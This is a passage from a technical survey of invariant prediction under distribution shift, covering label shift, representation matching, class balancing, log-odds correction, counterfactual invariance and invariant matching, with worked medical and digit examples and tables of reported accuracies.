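which is 0.5 if Y has variance 1 and 0.8 if it has variance 4. A measurement with fixed noise deserves more trust when the quantity itself varies more. If the mean of Y moves from 0 to 2 and its variance stays at 1, the slope stays at 0.5 but the best prediction goes from 0.5·X to 0.5·X + 1, much as a change in prevalence moves the intercept of the log-odds.

When the variances of Y are 1 and 4, IRM rejects X. IRMv1 does too, because for a rule a·X the derivative it penalizes is zero in both environments only at a = 0. The risk of a·X is (a − 1)²·Var(Y) + a², so V-REx with a large β selects a = 1, which has a risk of 1 in both environments. Where Y has variance 1, that is twice the lowest possible risk and the same as the risk of always predicting zero. V-REx reached the same rule when the target noise varied, but in that case the rule relied on an unstable effect,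 whereas here X is stable and only its coefficient is too large.

### Matching the representation

Marginal matching is the penalty that label shift damages most. If the symptoms given the disease are stable, the distribution of a representation Z in environment e is

Pₑ(Z) = πₑ·P(Z | Y=1) + (1 − πₑ)·P(Z | Y=0)

and the distributions in two environments differ by (π₁ − π₂)·[ P(Z | Y=1) − P(Z | Y=0) ]. With different prevalences, they match only if Z has the same distribution among the sick as among the healthy. Such a representation contains no information about the disease. The best it allows at the clinic is an error of 50%, and on the ward 10%.

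With more than two classes, the representation can keep some information about the class. If the class proportions are 20%, 30% and 50% in one environment and 30%, 20% and 50% in another, the representation has to merge the two classes whose proportions changed but can still separate the third from them. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove more generally that under label shift, no representation satisfies both marginal and class-conditional matching if its distributions for the classes are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted combination of the others.

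Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a lower bound that does not require stable symptoms. If ε₁ and ε₂ are a classifier's error rates in two environments, then

ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ ½ · ( d(Y) − d(Z) )²

Here d(Y) is the distance between the two label distributions and d(Z) the distance between the two distributions of the representation. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The theorem has three conditions:

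- The same predictor works on top of the representation in both environments.
- The label has two values, and the input determines it without noise.
- d(Y) is at least as large as d(Z).

If label distributions differ, making the representations more alike raises the bound, even with a separate feature map for each environment. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to any number of classes and to noisy labels, which is needed for the symptom example.

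For prevalences of 0.5 and 0.9, d(Y)² is 0.147, so under perfect matching the two error rates must add up to at least 0.073. This bound is weak. Any classifier built on a matched representation labels the same share of patients sick in both environments, and its error in each is at least the gap between that share and the true prevalence. The two errors must therefore add up to at least 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With stable symptoms, they must add up to at least 0.6, the sum of the 50% and 10% above. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest.

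In 2019 they also trained a network to recognise digits in one collection of images using labels from another. They trained a second network to tell the collections apart and the first to prevent this, a common way to match representations. Accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the labelled one kept rising. The decline fits the theory, since the collections have different class proportions, but it could partly come from differences in how the images look.

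Class-conditional matching has no such conflict with label shift. The symptom meets the condition because its distribution among the sick, and among the healthy, is the same in both places. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use the name "generalized label shift" for the assumption that some representation has this property, even if the raw inputs do not. They prove that if a classifier is built on such a representation, its error rates in the two environments add up to at most twice its error rate on its worst class. The threshold of 0 in the symptom example reaches this limit exactly, because its error rate is 15.9% on each class and therefore also 15.9% both at the clinic and on the ward.

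Even with a good representation, the threshold still has to be chosen. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) bounds the risk in a new environment by the training risk plus two terms. The first term adds up the change in each class's proportion times the loss on that class, and the second measures how far each class's features have moved. A perfectly matched representation makes only the second term zero. In the example with unequal variances, the bound for moving the threshold-0 rule from the ward to the clinic is 0.36, and the actual error is 0.23.

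Yeom and colleagues expect ordinary training to keep the first term small by lowering the loss on each class, but it may not lower the loss on a rare class. If only 10% of the patients on the ward are healthy, a model that calls everyone sick has an overall error of 10% but an error of 100% on the healthy patients.

Luo and Ren conclude that methods need class weights as well as a representation and a predictor. They also say that class-conditional matching is necessary for IRM. Their theorem assumes that the label distributions differ at least as much as the distributions of the representation, which they consider generally valid. The marked files are an exception, because the share of marked files goes from 10% to 90% while prevalence goes only from 50% to 90%. The mark passes IRM even though it fails class-conditional matching.

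### Balancing the classes

The simplest repair during training is to give both classes the same total weight in each environment. On the ward, each sick patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each healthy one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that weighting by class does not change the distribution of features, here the symptom, within each class. The log-odds become 2x in both places, and exact IRM allows the model to use the symptom.

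Balancing also fixes the other penalties. The risk in each environment becomes (L₁ + L₀)/2, so the V-REx penalty is zero for any rule based on the symptom, including the one it penalised when the variances were unequal. The weighted distribution of the symptom is also the same in both places, which satisfies marginal matching. In the regression example, weighting the environment with variance 4 by 2·exp(−3y²/8) gives Y a variance of 1 there, which makes the best slope 0.5 in both environments.

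The method needs labels and some examples of each class in every training environment. It also wastes data when a class is rare. By the rule of thumb used above for importance weights, balancing a sample from the ward reduces its effective size to 4·0.9·0.1 = 36% of the original. With 1% healthy patients, it would fall to about 4%.

The theory in Jiang and Veitch (2022), *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, relies on class proportions being the same in every environment. Under that condition, the best predictor that ignores the unstable features is also the same in every environment. Jiang and Veitch resampled PACS, a set of images in four styles, to balance its classes, but left the classes unequal in VLCS, a set of photographs from four collections. Averaged over the four test environments, IRM reached 78.3% accuracy on PACS and ERM reached 78.0%.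 On VLCS both reached 75.6%. Balancing did not give IRM a clear lead, though the two data sets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of balancing.

### Correcting the log-odds

A balanced classifier is the best one only for a hospital with a prevalence of 50%. If the new prevalence is known, Bayes' rule gives the correction. For any number of classes, one multiplies each predicted probability by the ratio of the new class proportion to the old one, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives this formula. (One line of the derivation equates the label's distribution given the features in the two environments, which label shift rules out. The formula needs the features' distribution given the label to be equal.)

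With two classes, the correction adds a constant to the log-odds. At 20% prevalence, the constant is −1.39, which moves the threshold from 0 to 0.69 and lowers the error from 15.9% to 11.2%. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that without the correction, even a perfect classifier for the training environment gives wrong probabilities. On the ward, for example, the clinic's classifier gives a patient with x = 0 a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9.

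The correction also works during training. Each environment gets its own fixed offset, log[πₑ/(1 − πₑ)], and the network learns only the part of the log-odds that all environments share. The rule 2x then satisfies exact IRM, and no data has to be discarded. The correction does not help with V-REx, which penalises the difference between the corrected rules' errors of 15.9% at the clinic and 7.0% on the ward.

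*Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) lists two assumptions behind such corrections. The distribution of features given the label must not change, and every class in the new environment must also occur in training, since otherwise the ratio of proportions is undefined. The predicted probabilities must also be accurate. Suppose a network is overconfident and outputs log-odds of 4x instead of 2x. At a prevalence of 50% this does not change its decisions, but adding 2.20 for the ward now moves the threshold only to −0.55, and the error is 8.7% instead of 7.0%. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the log-probabilities are inaccurate even without label shift, so *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) rescales them as well as shifting them.

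### Estimating the new proportions

Unlabelled data from the new hospital are enough to estimate its prevalence. The classifier with a threshold of 0 flags 84.1% of the sick and 15.9% of the healthy, and under label shift these rates are the same everywhere. If it flags 29.5% of the patients in a new hospital, the prevalence there is

(0.295 − 0.159) / (0.841 − 0.159) = 0.20

With more classes, the same calculation uses the confusion matrix C, which records how often each predicted class occurs together with each true class in training. If μ is the vector of predicted proportions in the new environment, the ratios of new to old proportions are C⁻¹μ. C must be invertible, so the classifier's predictions have to differ enough between classes. Inverting C also magnifies sampling errors, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead look for the non-negative ratios that fit μ most closely. They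 use these ratios to weight the training data before matching representations, which removes the conflict between marginal matching and different class proportions. In their 2020 experiments, the weighted versions of three matching methods did better than the originals, and the margin was wide when the proportions differed greatly.

*Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) describes another approach, which mixes the feature distributions of the training classes to match the new, unlabelled data as closely as possible. The proportions that give the closest match are the estimate of the class proportions in the new data.

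*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) estimates a separate class probability for each value of another feature, so the prevalence may change differently in different groups. Suppose that 60-year-olds with a disease have an average temperature of 39 °C in every hospital, and those without it average 37 °C. If the 60-year-olds in a new hospital average 37.5 °C, a quarter of them have the disease. The method needs the average temperature given age and disease to be stable, but not the relation between age and disease. Goddard and Xiang report better results than standard and invariance-based methods on simulated data and on measurements from a laboratory light tunnel.

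### When the symptoms change as well

All these repairs depend on the distribution of features within each class staying the same across environments. Suppose the new hospital has a prevalence of 20%, but its healthy patients have an average score of 0 instead of −1, perhaps because a milder illness with similar symptoms is going round. The table gives the error rates with and without this change in score.

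| Rule | Symptoms unchanged | Healthy average now 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced classifier, no correction | 15.9% | 43.2% |
| Corrected with the true prevalence | 11.2% | 27.1% |
| Corrected with the estimated prevalence | 11.2% | 48.7% |
| Best possible | 11.2% | 18.6% |

The classifier now flags half of the healthy patients, so the share of flagged patients rises to 56.8% and the formula gives a prevalence of 60%. The correction then lowers the threshold when it should raise it, and the result is worse than with no correction. Using the true prevalence helps, but the classifier still performs much worse than the best possible rule.

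Balancing fails in the same situation. If one training environment had the original symptoms and another the changed ones, the balanced log-odds would be 2x in one and x − 0.5 in the other, and IRM would still reject the score. Weighted marginal matching has a different weakness: it can match the overall distributions without matching each class to the same class in the other environment. Zhao and colleagues construct an example with equal class proportions and perfectly matched representations in which the two classes are swapped. Every classifier's error rates in the two environments add up to 1, although the paper's lower bound on that sum is 0.

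*Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) reports that in real applications, such as medical imaging and wildlife monitoring, label shift often occurs together with changes in the inputs. It cites two benchmarks built from such applications, WILDS and Wild-Time, as evidence.

Unlabelled data can sometimes reveal the problem. Under pure label shift, the scores in the new hospital must be a mixture of the two original groups. At the estimated prevalence of 60%, that mixture would have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 1.96. The actual scores have the same mean but a variance of only 1.16, so the label-shift assumption must be false. This check misses any change that produces another plausible mixture.

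The log-odds correction still works under the weaker assumption in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025), which lets the density of the features change within each class by a factor h(x) that is the same for all classes. The factor cancels in the ratio p(x | Y=1)/p(x | Y=0), so a change in prevalence still only adds a constant to the log-odds. But the share of each class that a classifier flags can change, so the confusion-matrix estimate of that constant may be wrong.

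*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the correction only to features that appear stable. The method finds features whose distribution within each class is the same across several labelled environments, estimates the new class proportions from unlabelled data, and retrains with the corresponding weights. Requiring stability across many environments can discard features that would be useful in the new one. A feature that was stable in every training hospital can also change in the next, as the healthy patients' scores did here.

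## Invariance when features are effects of the label

The direction of causation matters even when class proportions are the same everywhere. Wang and Veitch discuss a model that screened people at 11 clinics in Thailand for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the blood vessels of the retina. Its input was a photograph of the retina, which contains effects of the disease but not its causes. The photograph's brightness depends on the room's lighting, and staff might leave the light on more often for patients who see badly. Damaged vessels would then indicate the disease in the same way at every clinic, while brightness would indicate it only where staff do this.

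The advice to predict a label from its causes is useless here because none of the inputs are causes. Following it leaves only a constant prediction, which is wrong half the time if half the patients are sick. Predicting from the damaged vessels would be much more accurate, even though they are an effect of the label.

If class proportions are fixed, every penalty accepts such a stable effect. The distribution of the label and the distribution of the effect given the label are both the same in every environment, so the joint distribution of effect and label is too. The best final predictor, the risk, the residuals and both kinds of matching depend only on this joint distribution. Some penalties may still reject a stable cause, because its distribution can change even if the classes stay balanced. For example, the distribution of shapes changes when one environment has more scrawled digits.

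### Why a penalty cannot separate effects from causes

In the linear example, let w1, w2 and all three noise variances equal 1 in every training environment. The best predictor is then 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, with a risk of 0.5, compared with 1 for the causal rule X1. This predictor incurs no invariance penalty because the training environments are identical. If X2's equation changes at test time so that w2 = −1, the predictor's risk rises to 3.5. Always predicting zero has a risk of 2, and the causal rule still has a risk of 1.

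Varying v1 in training would not expose the problem. The two coefficients add up to 1, so the risk stays at 0.5 for any v1, and (0.5, 0.5) remains the best pair. IRM and V-REx therefore still accept the predictor. Invariant causal prediction identifies the cause here, because every set of variables that passes its test contains X1. But X1 and X2 together also pass, so the test gives no reason to leave X2 out of a predictor.

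If nothing varies between environments, even the direction of causation is undetermined. With Gaussian noise, the same data could come from a model that draws Y first, with variance 2, and then sets X1 = Y/2 plus noise of variance 0.5 and X2 = Y plus noise of variance 1. Both features are effects in this model, so predicting from the causes means always predicting zero. A penalty computed from the data has the same value under either model. Wang and Veitch make this point about a version of Colored MNIST that reduces each image to two binary features. With balanced classes, either the shape or the label could be a copy of the other with 25% errors.

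Whether to use a stable effect depends on which changes one expects. The interventions that Peters et al. and Arjovsky et al. consider can change the relationship between the label and any of its effects, so only the causes are safe to use. Wang and Veitch, like Jiang and Veitch, allow only the distribution of an unobserved common cause to change. This allows fewer environments, so more predictors are stable across all of them, including some that use effects.

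In the example, using X2 halves the risk as long as its equation holds. If w2 changes to −1 with probability p, the expected risk of the predictor that uses X2 is 0.5 + 3p, which is lower than the causal rule's when p is below 1/6. Training environments with the same w2 contain no information about p. Adding an environment with w2 = 0.5 would at least let IRM detect that the equation can change, since the best pair of coefficients in that environment is (0.8, 0.4). Without such an environment, deciding whether to use X2 requires knowledge of the mechanism. For example, the effect of diabetes on blood vessels is unlikely to reverse at another clinic, but a hospital can change its prescribing guidelines at any time.

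### Counterfactual invariance

One way to state that knowledge is to name the property that should not matter. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a common test of language models, which changes an irrelevant detail such as "Mexican food" to "Indian food" and checks whether the predicted sentiment changes. Let Z be the irrelevant property and X(z) the input as it would have been if Z had been z, with all else unchanged. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

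f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

This holds exactly when f uses only the part of the input that Z does not affect, written X⊥ below. Nobody observes both versions of the same text, so we cannot check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive conditions that such a predictor must satisfy in ordinary data that includes Z, and their method needs only one environment.

- If the label causes the features, the prediction must be independent of Z among examples with the same label.
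- If the features cause the label, and an unobserved common cause links the label to Z, the prediction must be independent of Z over all examples.
- If the features cause the label, and the link arises because inclusion in the data depends on both the label and Z, the prediction must again be independent of Z given the label. This case has two further requirements. The label and Z must have no common cause, and the rest of the text must give no further information about the label once X⊥ and Z are known. Veitch and colleagues call such an association purely spurious.

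Film reviews illustrate the first condition. The rating is the label and the genre is Z. Suppose half the ratings are good, and romantic comedies receive 90% of the good ratings and 10% of the bad ones. Suppose also that words of praise appear in 75% of reviews with good ratings and 25% of those with bad ratings, regardless of genre. Praise then appears in 70% of reviews of romantic comedies and 30% of the others. Penalizing that difference would discourage a model from using a stable effect of the rating, while a penalty computed separately for good and bad ratings would not.

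For the second condition, suppose the label is whether readers vote a product review helpful. Book reviews are upbeat and shoe reviews are not, and half of each are well written. Book readers vote more generously, finding 90% of the well-written reviews and 40% of the others helpful, compared with 60% and 10% for shoe readers. Good writing is equally common in upbeat and other reviews, so it passes the test over all examples. Among the helpful reviews, however, 69% of the book reviews and 86% of the shoe reviews are well written. Conditioning on the label creates this difference because book readers vote for badly written reviews more often.

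These comparisons are between values of Z, not between environments. With fixed class proportions, marginal matching between environments would allow the words of praise, but marginal matching between genres rules them out. When Z is a protected attribute such as sex, independence from Z over all examples is the fairness criterion called demographic parity, and independence from Z given the label is equalized odds. Counterfactual fairness therefore implies one or the other, depending on the causal structure.

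The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose Z is +1 or −1, and a feature W takes either value with equal probability, independently of Z. The prediction W·Z then has the same distribution for both values of Z, but changing Z flips the sign of every prediction. Veitch and colleagues penalise the distance between the distributions of predictions and hope that this also stabilises individual predictions. In their experiments on text it often did, provided the penalty matched the causal direction.

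Their next theorem concerns new environments that have the same causal relations and class proportions and differ only in the common cause or the selection. It gives conditions under which the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training risk also has the lowest risk of all such predictors in the new environment. When the label causes the features, no further condition is needed, because the joint distribution of X⊥ and the label stays the same. When the features cause the label and the two also share a common cause, the association must be purely spurious and the effects of X⊥ and the common cause on the label must be additive. If these effects interacted, the relation between X⊥ and the label could differ in every environment.

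The best invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case risk among all predictors. Suppose Adam Sandler appears in good comedies and in bad films of other genres. His name then helps to predict the rating in every environment, but a counterfactually invariant predictor ignores it because it depends on the genre. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor does have the lowest worst-case risk if the association is purely spurious and every value of Z occurs with more than one label. When the label causes the features, this holds because one of the possible environments has no association between Z and the label. No predictor does better in that environment than the best one based on X⊥, whose risk is the same in every environment.

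The method also assumes that X⊥ and Z have no common cause of their own. If they do, it discards more information than necessary.

### One definition of shift, three causal structures

In the retina example, the lighting may not have been recorded, so Wang and Veitch treat Z as unobserved and use the environment labels instead. They prove that three causal structures are possible when environments differ only in the distribution of U, the unobserved common cause of Z and the label. Another theorem gives the condition for each structure, and their rule for choosing a penalty is based on this theorem.

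| Structure | Role of the common cause U | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the stable features | U affects the label and Z | the distribution of X⊥ given the label |
| The stable features cause the label, and U affects the label directly | U does not affect X⊥ | the distribution of X⊥ |
| The stable features cause the label, and U reaches the label only through them | U affects X⊥ | the distribution of the label given X⊥ |

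The theorem states these conditions for every counterfactually invariant representation, not only for X⊥. This is correct for the first two rows, because any function of X⊥ has a fixed distribution if X⊥ does, but it is wrong for the last row. A constant representation does not depend on Z, but the distribution of the label given a constant is just the class proportions, which can change. Even with fixed proportions, a representation that keeps only the digit's class fails the condition in the example of neat and scrawled digits. The condition does hold for the whole of X⊥, so a penalty based on it can still find the full set of stable features, though it will reject some coarser summaries of them.

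The value of a stable representation also depends on which of the three structures holds. If the label causes the features and class proportions are fixed, a predictor built on the representation has the same risk everywhere. If U reaches the label only through X⊥, the best predictor from X⊥ is the same everywhere, though its risk can vary. If U affects the label directly, there is no guarantee without an assumption such as additive effects, because the label can depend jointly on U and X⊥ in any way.

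Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the inputs, removes the need to choose between these conditions. Wang and Veitch prove that it finds the best counterfactually invariant predictor under all three structures if the alterations cover every possible value of Z and leave X⊥ unchanged, and if the model must give all copies of an input the same representation. Real alterations may not meet these requirements. Brightening a photograph of a retina is harmless, but recolouring a photograph of a bird may make it look like another species.

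### Separating stable from unstable effects

Jiang and Veitch develop a method for the case where the label causes the features. It learns a stable predictor and a set of unstable features that help it adapt to a new environment. They assume that the label is discrete, that only the distribution of U changes, and that the stable part of the input does not influence the unstable part. For instance, the animal in a picture can change without the background changing.

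The predictor for environment e is a sum of log-odds,

fₑ(X) = g(X) + Mₑ·h(X)

where g should use only stable features and h only unstable ones, and the weights Mₑ can differ between environments. In their simplest test, shape matches a balanced binary label in 75% of cases everywhere, while colour matches it in 95% and 70% of cases in training and 10% at test. With both features coded as +1 or −1, the correct log-odds are 1.10·shape plus a multiple of colour, which is 2.94 and 0.85 in the training environments and −2.20 in the test environment.

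Under the assumptions of their theorem, the label separates the two parts of the input, so g and h must be independent given the label if they use the right features. The converse fails because independence is symmetric, so g and h would also be independent given the label if they swapped features, with g using colour and h using shape.

The sum rules out this exchange. If g contained a fixed multiple of colour, h would also have to contain colour to correct that multiple in each environment, and g and h would then not be independent given the label. In this example, the two requirements together identify the right division. Jiang and Veitch acknowledge that the requirements do not always do this, and leave guarantees of robustness to future work.

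In practice, one neural network computes all the features. g is a fixed linear function of some of them, and each environment has its own linear correction. Training minimises a weighted sum of the risks with and without the correction, subject to each correction being optimal for its environment. As in IRMv1, a penalty on the squared gradient replaces this inner optimisation. A second penalty measures the covariance of g and the correction within each class, averaged over the classes. Zero average covariance is a weaker condition than independence, since a positive covariance in one class can cancel a negative one in another.

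The table gives test accuracy in percent, before and after adjusting the last layer on ten labelled test examples.

| | ERM | IRM | Jiang and Veitch's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two binary features, before | 10.0 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
| Two binary features, after | 11.6 | 74.3 | 89.3 |
| Colored MNIST, before | 28.2 | 60.0 | 70.3 |
| Colored MNIST, after | 27.3 | 60.2 | 85.3 |

The ten examples are enough to learn that the correlation between colour and the label has reversed, which allows up to 90% accuracy with the binary features. IRM gains nothing from the examples because its representation has discarded colour. The lead over IRM on Colored MNIST before adaptation is less convincing evidence, because Jiang and Veitch chose the settings on a validation environment where the correlation had already reversed, with colour matching the label in 20% of cases.

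On images of tissue from several hospitals, the method reached 77.7% accuracy at a new hospital, compared with 70.8% for ERM and 71.6% for IRM. On PACS and VLCS, its average accuracy was only 0.9 points above ERM's. On the sketches in PACS, it reached 62.1%, compared with 65.4% for ERM. Jiang and Veitch suspect that the training images, which were all in colour, were not varied enough to show which features were unstable.

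They also built a case that violates the assumptions, in which one feature is a cause of the label and directly alters the other feature, so the two are no longer independent given the label. The method's accuracy before adaptation was 43.5%, worse than guessing, while IRM reached 69.6%.

### Effects that reverse

A new hospital may be unable to supply even ten labelled examples. Unlabelled inputs are easier to get, and marginal matching can use them to align the new hospital with a labelled one. But it may align the wrong classes, as in Zhao and colleagues' example. Wu and colleagues call a feature label-flipping if its correlation with some class has opposite signs in training and at test. Suppose half the patients in each hospital are sick, and staff mark the files of sick patients in the training hospital but of healthy patients in the new one. Half the files in each hospital then have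 a mark, so the mark satisfies marginal matching perfectly. Predictions based on the mark are all correct in training and all wrong in the new hospital. Increasing the weight of the penalty cannot help, because the penalty on the mark is already zero.

Class-conditional matching between labelled training hospitals would exclude the mark if any of them used the opposite rule. Wu and colleagues use the term "conditionally invariant components" for features whose distribution given the label is the same in every training environment and at test. With fixed class proportions, their main bound becomes

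test error ≤ average training error + D

D is the largest change, between a training environment and the test environment, in how often a classifier built on the features gives a particular answer for examples of any one class. Computing D requires test labels, but Wu and colleagues bound it for a linear model in which the label causes the features and each environment shifts the class averages. The bound requires the test shift to lie in directions in which the training environments already differ. If the shifts are random, the number of training environments must grow in proportion to the number of directions. The bound therefore doesn't cover an effect whose equation first changes at test, such as X2 in the linear example.

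A stable classifier can be used to detect when another classifier has failed. If the two disagree about a patient, at least one is wrong, so the other classifier's test error is at least the rate of disagreement on the test inputs minus the stable classifier's error, which is the same as in training. With 60% disagreement and a stable error of 5%, the other classifier must be wrong at least 55% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove a different bound, which adds the rise in disagreement from training to test to the other classifier's training error and subtracts twice the stable error. This bound is never higher than the simpler one, and in the same example it would be 46% if the other classifier had a training error of 1% and the two disagreed on 5% of training inputs.

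Wu and colleagues found their bound too loose on simulated data, where the stable classifier was only about 80% accurate. The bound became more informative when they considered only inputs on which that classifier was confident. Their corollary allows any subset of inputs, but it does not hold for all of them. For example, the marked files belong only to sick patients in the training hospital and only to healthy patients in the new hospital. A stable classifier that errs only on healthy patients would make no errors on the marked files in training but could make many at test. The corollary does hold if stable features define the subset, as when inputs are selected by the stable classifier's confidence.

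The same features can also fix marginal matching. Wu and colleagues match the joint distribution of the new features and the stable ones between a training environment and the test environment. If a stable symptom agrees with the disease in 80% of cases, it agrees with the mark on 80% of files in the training hospital but 20% in the new one, so joint matching excludes the mark.

They prove that joint matching finds only features that are stable given the label, under several conditions. All classes must be equally common, the label must cause the features with the same additive noise everywhere, the new features must be linear in the inputs, and the match must be exact. If the known stable features are also linear, their average must be different for each class. The resulting classifier is at least as accurate at test time as the best one built on the known stable features, provided the new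 representation has at least as many dimensions as those features. Nonlinear stable features require a stronger condition on their averages and higher moments.

Wu and colleagues tested this on simulated data with six stable features, six whose averages shift and six whose relation to the label reverses. (Their description of which environments are reversed doesn't match their formula. Only the formula makes the last training environment differ from the test environment, as the experiment requires.) They also rotated MNIST digits by a different angle in each environment and added a white bar whose correlation with the label alternated between 0.8 and −0.8. The simulation had balanced classes, and the digit experiment didn't deliberately vary class proportions. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

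| Method | Simulated data | Digits with a white bar |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on the last training environment | 58.9 | 87.8 |
| Marginal matching with that environment | 34.5 | 91.0 |
| Class-conditional matching | 81.8 | 89.1 |
| Joint matching | 85.4 | 93.5 |
| IRM | 80.2 | 88.4 |
| V-REx | 80.4 | 89.5 |

Marginal matching fell below chance on the simulated data, where it gave large weights to the reversed features. On the digits it beat ERM, though it appeared to rely on the white bar when its penalty was weighted much more heavily. Using all the training environments raised marginal matching to 82.0% and 92.8%, which makes sense because the labelled data then contains both directions of the relationship between the reversed features and the label. The single training environment was deliberately chosen to be hard, so the 34.5% shows that reversal can happen, but not how often.

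In another of their simulations, no effects were stable, because the averages of all ten features shifted in every environment, and by much more at test. Class-conditional matching reached 55.9%, about the same as ERM's 56.1%, because it could cancel only the shifts present in its three training environments. Marginal matching reached 87.6% because it could find the direction of the new shift from the unlabelled test inputs and use a linear rule that ignores that direction.

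## A causal relation that itself changes

The label's relation to its causes has stayed fixed in most of the examples so far. Suppose instead that blood pressure rises twice as fast with age in one town as in another, perhaps because of diet. With X1 for age and Y for blood pressure,

Y = c·X1 + NY

where c is 1 in the first town and 2 in the second, and X1 and NY have variance 1 in both. This is concept shift on the cause, and no rule based on age alone is the best one in both towns.

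The rule a·X1 has a risk of (a − c)² + 1. ERM selects a = 1.5, which has a risk of 1.25 in both towns. The V-REx penalty on this rule is zero even though c differs between the towns, so V-REx selects it too, at any β. At a = 1.5, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty, 2a·(a − c), is +1.5 in the first town and −1.5 in the second. Both derivatives are zero only at a = 0, so the only rule based on age that satisfies IRMv1 always predicts zero, with risks of 2 and 5. IRMv1 therefore discards a useful feature, since 1.5·X1 has a lower risk than predicting zero in any town where c is above 0.75.

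V-REx misses the change because the risk is quadratic in c, so a rule can have equal risks at two values of c and different risks at others. The risk of 1.5·X1 is 1.25 at c = 1 and c = 2, but 3.25 at c = 3 and 7.25 at c = 4. A third training town with c = 4 would reveal the problem, because no value of a is equally far from 1, 2 and 4. By contrast, the risk is linear in each noise variance, so a rule with equal risks at two values of a variance has the same risk at every value.

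Marginal matching also accepts age, since age has the same distribution in both towns. Comparing the residuals alone can miss the change too. If all the variables are Gaussian, the residuals of 1.5·X1 have the same distribution in both towns. But they correlate negatively with age in the first town and positively in the second, so finding the change requires examining them together with age.

### When an effect is steadier than the cause

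Suppose the model can also use the dose of medicine, X2 = Y + N2, where N2 has variance 0.1 and doctors in both towns prescribe the same way. Using X2 as the prediction gives a risk of 0.1 and an IRMv1 penalty of 0.04 in each town, compared with a penalty of 2.25 for 1.5·X1. X2 therefore has a lower IRMv1 objective than always predicting zero for any λ below 85. ERM selects 0.11·X1 + 0.93·X2, which has a risk of 0.093 in both towns, so V-REx selects the same rule.

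Relying on the dose is reasonable if the prescribing rule is the more stable relation. If that rule reverses in a new town, so that X2 = −Y + N2, the risk of predicting with X2 is 8.1 where c = 1 and 20.1 where c = 2. Predicting with 1.5·X1 still has a risk of 1.25 in both cases.

### Recovering the coefficient from unlabelled data

A stable effect can replace the cause, and it can also be used to find the new value of c in a town without recorded labels. If the dose follows blood pressure in a fixed way, regressing dose on age gives the slope c without requiring Y.

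Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, build a method on this idea. In their example, Y has a second cause, W, whose coefficient stays fixed, and X1 also affects X2 directly:

Y = c·X1 + W + NY,  X2 = Y + X1 + N2

The variables X1, W, NY and N2 are independent and have variance 1. The best prediction of Y from all three features is

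½(c − 1)·X1 + ½·W + ½·X2

which depends on c. The best prediction of X2 from X1 and W is M = (c + 1)·X1 + W, which also depends on c. Substituting M into the first formula removes c:

½·M − X1 + ½·X2

The coefficients ½, −1 and ½ are the same in every environment. To use the rule in a new town, one estimates M from that town's unlabelled data and substitutes it. This is a partial invariance, in that the relation between the label and its causes changes, but a transformed relation with M as an extra feature stays the same.

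The table compares this rule with ERM in the infinite-data limit, where half of ERM's training data has c = 1 and half has c = 2.

| | c = 1 or 2 (training) | c = −1 | c = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.56 | 1.74 | 8.85 |
| Rule with M re-estimated | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Learning the fixed coefficients requires at least two training environments. Within one environment, M is just a combination of X1 and W, so many sets of coefficients give the same predictions. In a second environment with a different c, M is a different combination, and only one set of coefficients works in both.

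Du and Xiang call such a relation an invariant matching property. They prove that it exists under these main conditions:

- All the relations are linear, and the causal graph is the same in every environment.
- Y has at least one effect among the features. Without one, the inputs would look the same whatever the value of c.
- If the equations of the features can change too, at least one effect of Y must keep its equation, and that effect must not lie downstream of another effect whose equation changes.
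- The chosen feature's prediction must depend on the changed coefficients. This can fail if several influences happen to cancel exactly.

If the variance of NY also changes, the best weight on X2 changes and the formula above no longer holds. The simpler relation M − X1 still gives c·X1 + W, the best prediction from the two causes, but it does not use the patient's own dose.

### How well the matching works

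Nobody knows in advance which features satisfy the conditions, so Du and Xiang search for them. Each candidate consists of a feature to predict, the features that predict it, and the features that predict Y. The method keeps the candidates whose relation fits all the training environments and whose prediction errors are low, then averages their predictions. The number of candidates grows from about 33,000 with eight features to 143 million with 15.

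Du and Xiang simulated 500 data sets with eight features and five training environments. The changes to Y's coefficients were up to five times as large at test as in training. None of the comparison methods improved on least squares when only Y's equation changed, and the new method had a clear advantage when the features' equations changed too. The theorem sets one condition on the features that predict Y and another on the features that predict the other feature. When only Y's equation changed, the selected candidates met the first condition 94% of the time but the second only 75% of the time. When Du and Xiang gradually disturbed the one effect that should have stayed fixed, the median error rose little, but the spread of errors grew rapidly.

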